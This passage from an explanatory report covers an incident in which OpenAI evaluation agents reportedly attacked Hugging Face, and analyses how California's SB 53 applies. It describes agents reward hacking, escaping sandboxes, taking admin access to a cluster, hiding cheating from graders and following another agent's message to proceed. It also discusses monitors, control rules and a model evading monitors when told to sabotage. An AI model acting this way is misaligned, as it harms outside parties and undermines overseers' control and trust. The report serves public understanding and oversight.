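| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI's first statement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of what the agents were doing on OpenAI's own network. But Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack by itself days earlier, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out. On 17 July, OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

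The intrusion was also larger than it first appeared. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board.

METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover the signs OpenAI had missed in May and June, which were the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own account is the main source for those signs.

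### OpenAI's explanation

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try forbidden methods.

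Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical. Others noticed that the activity was probably unauthorised but went ahead when another agent posted a message telling them to.

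OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In the runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and weaknesses, and this sometimes earned them higher scores.

This behavior was misalignment in the framework's sense because no malicious user was involved, but the agents were not plotting against the company. Some tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts it saw altered the records its monitors rely on.

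Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. They got past the sandboxes, which is part of what the misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent. But the harm fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### The safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It wrote on 21 July that the safeguards it had just announced for long-running models were also "intentionally not enabled during this evaluation".

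That is a sound reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse to hack, but a much weaker one to stop monitoring the model, because a monitor can run during a test without lowering the score. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had been monitoring the reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in "a significant majority" of internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the intrusion.

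According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reported that running a model with the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both findings come from tests done after the incident. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to recognise such behaviour, so the first finding may overstate how well the system available in early July would have performed.

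A working alert would not have been enough by itself. On 27 June, staff had received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

### The Midas Project's renewed argument

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project saw the intrusion as confirmation of his group's complaint. He told Nolan that the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had the long-range autonomy OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, "so where are the safeguards now". Johnston was accepting OpenAI's reading of the framework and arguing that its condition, long-range autonomy, had now been met.

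He is very probably right about autonomy. The agents worked for days, changed their approach when something failed and broke into a defended company. OpenAI nearly conceded this in its technical report, where it advised organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy covers what a model can do, though, and hundreds of agents took part in this attack. An agent that got stuck could pick up where another had left off, so it is hard to say how far a single agent would have got. But copies of one model did most of the work without people coordinating them, so it would be odd to treat their collaboration as a substitute for autonomy.

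The argument is weaker on scale. The disputed requirement covers large-scale internal deployment, which may not include a handful of researchers testing a prototype, even on the critics' reading. OpenAI seems to make this distinction too, since its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research and internal deployment as separate stages, with sandboxes as the main protection in the first and close monitoring in the second. If the test counted as research, the framework had a gap that neither side had noticed in February.

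Johnston's question is harder to answer for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated that model High in cybersecurity, and its staff used it for ordinary work. Sol played a smaller part in the attack and partly repeated techniques that other agents had discovered, so the intrusion is less direct evidence of its autonomy. But OpenAI wrote on 21 July that models such as Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex hacking operations over long periods. On its own reading, OpenAI should at least have published a finding on whether Sol had long-range autonomy, but the GPT-5.6 card contained none.

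OpenAI did not answer this argument when Fortune asked about the incident. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The company also did not say whether the models had reached Critical, as Johnston and several other experts believed. Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because a Critical model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified.

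### How far the events bear on February

None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The attack came at least five months after its release, and OpenAI had trained the main model in the attack specifically to persist and collaborate. GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI also described the behaviour as novel, which suggests, if anything, that its earlier models were less capable of it.

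The events weaken two of the assumptions behind OpenAI's February decision. One was that its tests would reveal a dangerous change in time. OpenAI wrote that the long-running model's failures were "not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations", and it had only proxy evaluations for autonomy.

The other was that agents' good behaviour in everyday work reliably showed how they would behave elsewhere. OpenAI's reassuring figures on misalignment came from monitoring internal coding sessions, where its agents had mostly behaved well. The attack began in a different setting, with tasks that may have been impossible, very long working times and messages from other agents. A low rate of misbehaviour in the coding sessions is weak evidence of how agents will behave under those conditions.

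The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet, and by then the attack on Hugging Face was over. The delay shows the limits of after-the-fact monitoring, and OpenAI was right to concede in February that its monitoring was inadequate. The attack also showed that internal use could put people outside the company at risk.

### The August pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the intrusion and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

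OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

OpenAI also said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's own post was milder and called for an approach that "builds on and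 extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The post did not mention the wording dispute or the clarification promised in February.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had placed at this level, which implies that it had not given the rating to the research model behind the intrusion.

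OpenAI, which had put misuse first in February, wrote that it had to guard against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. It said the second danger applied to internal development as well as to release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, again had a section on internal deployment, which the GPT-5.6 cards had lacked. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use. OpenAI monitored all of Astra's tool use, and the monitors could page people with the power to stop a task.

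For an early test, OpenAI planted tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage. The monitoring OpenAI had just extended may therefore become less reliable as its models improve.

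### The clarification OpenAI promised

By early December, OpenAI appeared not to have published the clearer version of the framework it had promised in February. The newest version still seems to be from April 2025, and its disputed line requires the safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said of its guidelines, "We’re working on a framework to codify these practices."

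OpenAI came closest to a clarification in the Astra card, where it wrote that its framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" because of "Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". By citing both cyber capabilities and autonomy, the company kept to the reading of the framework it had announced in February.

The sentence doesn't settle which side's reading is right, because a developer can give two reasons for a safeguard when either would have been enough. OpenAI also did not use the framework's term, "long-range autonomy", or say how it had determined that Astra had this capability. The framework requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so Astra would have needed them on either side's reading.

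OpenAI's practice has moved partly towards the critics' position. Its new monitoring rule depends on a model's overall capability, and applies even if staff have not found the model to be autonomous. But the rule starts at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would not cover a model like GPT-5.3-Codex, which is High in cybersecurity but weaker than Sol. OpenAI's published framework is still unclear about what such a model needs.

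## What SB 53 requires and whether the complaint fits it

Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety policy only if the law covers the company and the policy is the one that the law makes binding. The second condition is a problem for the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI breached its Preparedness Framework, because the first document that OpenAI is known to have labelled as its SB 53 framework came out almost four months after GPT-5.3-Codex.

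### What the law requires

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Business and Professions Code, beginning at section 22757.10. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text in a database of AI laws. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning.

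Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition is limited to incidents in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
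- evades the control of its developer or user

The risk can come from developing or using a model as well as from releasing it.

Each large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, which the law defines as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The latter includes the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which the disputed misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent. The law lets the developer choose its approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in a September analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular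 standards".

A developer must review its framework every year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

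SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The penalty for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it, so the Midas Project could publicise an alleged violation but could not sue OpenAI under SB 53.

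### Whether the law covers OpenAI

OpenAI accepts that SB 53 applies to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the subsidiary OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the law. When the company answered the complaint in February, it said that it complied and did not claim to be exempt.

Commentators disagreed about the computing threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists OpenAI among about five to eight covered companies, but also puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs. If no company had begun a run that large, the law would not yet cover anyone. *SB 53 FAQs*, which explains an earlier draft of the bill, reports that OpenAI and xAI were the only developers then known to have met both the computing test and the draft's revenue test. OpenAI's acceptance that the law covers it makes that account more credible.

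It is less certain that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model. A company's framework has to apply to its frontier models, so a company might argue that the law does not bind it to the framework when it uses a smaller model. OpenAI has not made this argument. When a developer builds on an earlier model, the law also counts the computing used to train that model, which makes it harder to exempt a new version by pointing to a short final round of training. But the total for GPT-5.3-Codex is unknown, and the Attorney General would have to establish it if OpenAI contested whether the model qualified.

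### Which document was binding in February

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and wrote in it that, under SB 53, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". It is unknown whether OpenAI named any document for that purpose in January, when the law took effect, and no such designation has surfaced. SB 53 requires a company to publish its framework conspicuously on its website, but not to file it with the state.

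Anthropic avoided this uncertainty by announcing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which Gallagher says it published just before the law took effect.

Fortune described the legal status of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in two ways. In February, Nolan reported the Midas Project's claim and described OpenAI's safety commitments as "now legally binding under California law". In July, Nolan called the framework "a voluntary commitment by OpenAI, rather than a legal requirement". Both descriptions could have been correct when published. By July, OpenAI had named another document as its legal framework, so the July description does not show that the Preparedness Framework was voluntary in February.

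There is a good case that the Preparedness Framework was binding then. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by what it does, not by its title or a formal designation. OpenAI's framework fits the definition well because it sets capability thresholds, requires safeguards and assigns responsibility for decisions. The legislature also wrote in the act's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry practice, so it evidently had existing policies in mind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted OpenAI among twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025.

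OpenAI's response also suggests that the Preparedness Framework is its binding document under SB 53. When Nolan asked about the law, the company defended its interpretation of the framework, and Nolan does not report it arguing that the framework had no legal force. A press statement is not a legal admission, but if a different document were binding, naming it would have been a simple and strong answer.

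OpenAI would still have arguments in court. It published version 2 five months before the governor signed SB 53, so it cannot have written that version to satisfy the act. The framework also addresses much larger disasters than SB 53 does. OpenAI now says the framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and it could argue that the law should not punish a company for falling short of practices it adopted voluntarily.

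The difference in scale does not help OpenAI much. The law covers incidents that kill more than 50 people, and the Preparedness Framework covers those that kill thousands, which are the worst part of the law's range. If the framework left out the rest of that range, or any of the ten required subjects, it may have been inadequate under the law, but it could still have been the only framework OpenAI had.

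The argument about voluntary extras works only if a company has a separate document containing its binding commitments. Without one, OpenAI would have had no frontier AI framework from 1 January to 28 May, and failing to publish a framework is also a violation, with the same maximum penalty. The Attorney General could plead in the alternative that OpenAI broke its framework or that it did not have one, though the Midas Project's complaint alleges only the first.

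On the public evidence, the Preparedness Framework was probably the binding document on 5 February. An archived web page from January could overturn that conclusion if it named a different document.

### What OpenAI changed in May

In the post announcing the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The two documents differ in ways that matter for the complaint.

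| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | 15 April 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| **Role under SB 53** | None stated | OpenAI's frontier AI framework |
| **Harm it addresses** | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| **Levels of risk** | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
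| **Misalignment safeguards for a model with High cyber skills** | Required for large-scale internal deployment, subject to the dispute over autonomy | No specific requirement |

The middle tier for cyber offence closely follows the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, but the new document has no line like the one in dispute. It treats loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as a separate category. OpenAI sorts models within that category by their autonomy, their ability to deceive and their potential to take unauthorised action. A model reaches Tier 2 when it roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, so a strong cyber rating alone would not put it there.

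This arrangement is closer to OpenAI's reading of the old rule than to the critics', but looser than either. Forlini reported that OpenAI had committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the document describes mitigations only in general terms. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It says the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement. For internal use, the processes apply only "in some cases".

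Publishing the new framework in May could not cancel any violation in February, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with whatever framework is in force at the time. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June instead, critics could still have accused it of breaking the Preparedness Framework, but they would have had difficulty showing that this violated SB 53. If the new document replaced the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, OpenAI arguably also owed the public a justification for the change. Its announcement explains the new document's purpose but does not mention a replacement.

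### How a court might read an ambiguous commitment

If the Preparedness Framework was binding, a court would have to decide whether the disputed line committed OpenAI to anything in February. The two sides agree on the wording but dispute whether it makes long-range autonomy a condition. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework, so a court would probably borrow one from another area of law.

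If the framework were a contract, the law would favour the critics. Section 1654 of California's Civil Code provides that, when other rules leave a contract uncertain, courts interpret it most strongly against the party that caused the uncertainty, and OpenAI wrote the whole framework. Courts also give little weight to an intention that one side never expressed, so OpenAI's later account of what it meant would count for less than the risk column, which it published in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because nobody negotiated the framework with OpenAI or paid for its promises.

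Administrative law would give OpenAI a better argument. Federal courts sometimes defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation, partly because the agency understands the subject and knows what it was trying to achieve. OpenAI could claim the same expertise. But an agency enforces its rules against others, while OpenAI was interpreting a rule that restricted its own conduct, so deferring to it would let the company decide whether it had complied.

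OpenAI could also argue that it is unfair to fine anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Courts take this concern seriously when the state writes the rule, because people need to know what the law forbids. The argument is much weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself and had ten months to clarify it.

The legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which include transparency and public trust. The instruction applies to the act, not to each company's framework, but a court could reasonably conclude that a published commitment means what an informed member of the public would take it to mean.

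The critics would therefore have the stronger case on this point, though they could still lose. If OpenAI lost, good faith would not excuse it, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. An honest misreading could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

### Whether the system card changed the framework

OpenAI called its release-day note a clarification. If the note only clarified the framework, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish anything further, but OpenAI would have to show that the 2025 text already included the autonomy condition. If the note added the condition, it removed a required safeguard from a whole class of models, which would almost certainly be a material modification.

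If the note is treated as a modification of the framework, it does not satisfy the law, which required OpenAI to publish "the modified frontier AI framework" conspicuously on its website, along with a justification. The note was not a modified framework, and OpenAI appears not to have published one by 7 March 2026, 30 days after the release.

SB 53 lets a developer include some required information in a system card, but this allowance covers transparency reports, which describe a particular model. The law has no similar provision for changes to the framework. This difference is sensible because someone who wants to know a company's current rules should not have to search the safety report for every model it has released.

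OpenAI could lawfully have added the autonomy condition by publishing an amended framework with a justification, since SB 53 does not forbid developers from weakening their frameworks. The amendment would not have excused any earlier failure to comply.

### Whether OpenAI left a commitment unmet

OpenAI has conceded that its monitoring would not support a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, and it has not claimed that it met the disputed requirement another way. It therefore did not meet a commitment if the critics' reading is right and its internal use was large-scale. If OpenAI's own reading is right, the answer depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which remains uncertain.

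A developer can violate SB 53 without harming anyone. It is liable when it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so a missing report could be enough. Danger affects the severity of the violation, so a purely procedural breach should draw a smaller penalty than one that left a dangerous agent uncontrolled.

The state may have evidence that the public has not seen. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using GPT-5.3-Codex internally, it had to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments on their websites (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July 2025).

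Employees might also be able to tell the Attorney General how OpenAI's staff understood the disputed line when they wrote it. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the law. It is unknown whether anyone has done so.

### Whether OpenAI made a misleading statement

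The ban on misleading statements would matter even if the Preparedness Framework were not binding, because it covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, as well as statements about compliance with the framework that SB 53 requires.

The most obvious candidate is OpenAI's statement, in the introduction to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, that it was "activating the associated safeguards". But a court would probably read that phrase together with the note near the end of the card, where OpenAI disclosed that it did not consider the misalignment safeguards required.

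The spokesperson's statement that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" is even harder to challenge, because it mostly expresses an opinion. To show that it was misleading, the Attorney General would need evidence that OpenAI did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it. The spokesperson also told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations". That claim is easier to challenge because the evidence was mixed, but OpenAI had disclosed that it lacked a robust test.

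The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. OpenAI's note is evidence of both, as is the independent commentary that found the same ambiguity in 2025. Internal messages could undercut that evidence, for example by showing that staff had always understood the safeguards to be mandatory. Without such messages, the legal case against OpenAI is weakest on this exception.

### What a violation could cost

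The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies that the law covers. It is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold, which takes in that much in under 18 hours. Gallagher compares the penalty with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

The total fine depends on how a court would count violations, which SB 53 does not explain. If OpenAI's failure to have the safeguards was one continuing violation, the maximum fine for it would be $1 million. If each day counted as a separate violation, the maximum for four weeks would be $28 million. Nolan reported that fines could run into the millions depending on severity and duration, but SB 53 mentions only severity.

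SB 53 does not limit remedies under other laws, so a company that broke a public promise about safety could also be sued under those laws. In November, the California Attorney General's Office filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over later incidents. The filing alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and its caption cites unfair competition and nuisance law instead of SB 53.

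### The argument over self-written rules

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength. As Gallagher summarises his view, AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so people with technical expertise should lead. The disputed requirement gives this view some support. OpenAI, which knows its own models well, saw that a model's hacking skill could help it escape the company's controls, and wrote a specific safeguard against that. Legislators might not have thought of this safeguard, or might have written it into a statute that soon went out of date.

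Legislators also had a political reason to let companies write the rules. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to use reasonable safeguards subject to outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Before SB 53 became law, legislators narrowed it too, as the Assembly committee's two analyses show.

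| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of compliance | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Ban on misleading statements | No good-faith exception | Good-faith exception |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |

The final law lowered the maximum penalty and raised the revenue threshold, so the penalty fell even further as a share of the smallest covered company's annual revenue, from 10% to 0.2%.

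Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that companies need outside standards as well as outside checks. She agrees with Ball that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical rules, but objects to leaving them to the companies that must follow them. An auditor might find that a company had complied perfectly with a framework that required almost nothing. She gives the example of Anthropic, whose framework for SB 53 she considers much thinner than its voluntary policy.

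SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their promises but doesn't require any particular promise, which gives every company a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. OpenAI's two frameworks illustrate this incentive. The older one contains a specific commitment that led to a legal accusation, while the one OpenAI has since designated for SB 53 contains no equivalent. Nothing shows that OpenAI wrote the newer document to avoid such accusations.

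Gallagher also describes the pressure on companies that keep precise rules. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its commitments had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Such pressure could affect a judgement like OpenAI's finding about long-range autonomy, because a different finding would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not have ready.

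Other critics focus on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex did reach the public through a watchdog and a news article. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent", whereas a stronger law would require verified compliance. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

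OpenAI now favours a stronger law. Its *Public policy agenda* supports SB 53 and similar state laws, including "enforceable accountability" for developers that fail to meet their responsibilities. In August, the company asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company could not remove that requirement by editing its framework, but the requirement would not provide anyone to settle disputes over the framework's wording.

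Gallagher models outside standards on financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. She also cites Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal that governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. If such a body had existed in January, OpenAI could have asked it, before using a High cyber model at scale, whether the model needed misalignment safeguards.

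## How SB 53 has been enforced since the complaint

By early December 2026, ten months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, California had taken no known public action on the accusation. The state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents, but the lawsuit's caption cites laws much older than SB 53. The February complaint has therefore led to no known court case that would decide when SB 53 makes a company's safety policy binding, or how to read a policy whose wording is unclear.

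### Silence on the February complaint

There is no public record of a lawsuit, settlement, fine or official finding about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General's office could still be conducting a confidential inquiry, since in February it would not confirm or deny one.

The silence does not show that the state's lawyers agreed with OpenAI either. They could have agreed with the critics' reading and still thought that a dispute over one line in a table, with no known victim, would make a poor first case under a new law.

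The state may also still have time to sue. Section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure generally gives it one year to seek a statutory penalty, and SB 53 sets no period of its own, so a suit over the release itself would be due by early February 2027. The state could try to extend that deadline by arguing that the violation continued for as long as OpenAI used the model without the safeguards.

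### The September allegations

On 14 September, Forlini reported a new analysis in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. The group now relied on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had named in May as its framework under the law. In that document, OpenAI says it will assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

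OpenAI later published system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. None of them mentioned the tiers. OpenAI instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

A reader could roughly convert one scale into the other for cyber offence, but the Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for loss of control or harmful manipulation. The Midas Project stressed loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about since the summer's incidents.

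OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. As it had in May, it said the newer document explains how its existing practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". The company did not say in this reply whether it had assigned the tiers. It seems to regard the newer document as a description of work it already does, which is hard to reconcile with having named that document as the framework it must follow under SB 53.

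| | February complaint | September analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |
| **Policy OpenAI allegedly broke** | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| **Was the policy binding under SB 53?** | Probably | Yes, by OpenAI's own designation |
| **Alleged failure** | No misalignment safeguards for internal use | No risk tiers in the system cards |
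| **Main uncertainty** | Whether the requirement depended on long-range autonomy | Whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers or only assign them |

The September allegation is much easier to check than the February complaint, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. Judging the February complaint requires deciding what an ambiguous rule meant and perhaps what the model could do. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments it makes under its framework, and of their results, when it releases a new frontier model. That would weaken a defense that OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private. OpenAI has a better excuse for omitting the loss-of-control tiers, since it described most of them as exploratory.

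No public enforcement action on the September allegation is known either. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three system cards counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category counts separately. If only a published label was missing, the allegation is less serious than if safeguards had been missing.

### The Attorney General's investigation

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion about a week before the Midas Project's new analysis appeared. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, quotes him describing his office as "engaged with this incident since the start". Bonta also said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security,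 privacy and civil rights. The summary does not list SB 53 among these laws, but a press statement may not reflect everything investigators are considering.

Bonta had leverage over OpenAI outside SB 53, through a binding agreement he signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. It predates GPT-5.3-Codex, so the state could have asked what the committee concluded about the release, but there is no public evidence that it did.

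The state served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the lawsuit. At the time, OpenAI had paused training its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents". Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that obstruction is one of the suit's main accusations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Outsiders cannot tell which description is fairer without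 seeing the subpoenas and OpenAI's full response.

The dispute is relevant to the February complaint because the Attorney General enforces SB 53. If his office struggled to get records about a widely reported attack, a watchdog has little chance of getting the internal assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy.

### The lawsuit of 16 November

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its controls. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes two legal theories: that the inadequate safeguards broke consumer protection law, and that they created a public nuisance.

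According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's introduction to the suit does not define loss of control, so the figure may combine serious break-outs with minor ones. The introduction also describes other attacks on outsiders, including on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

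OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that Bonta appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company takes misalignment seriously and wants practical safety standards for the whole industry. The fact that other labs face the same problem may be relevant to how foreseeable or avoidable the attack was, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI broke its own policies, which differ from those of other labs.

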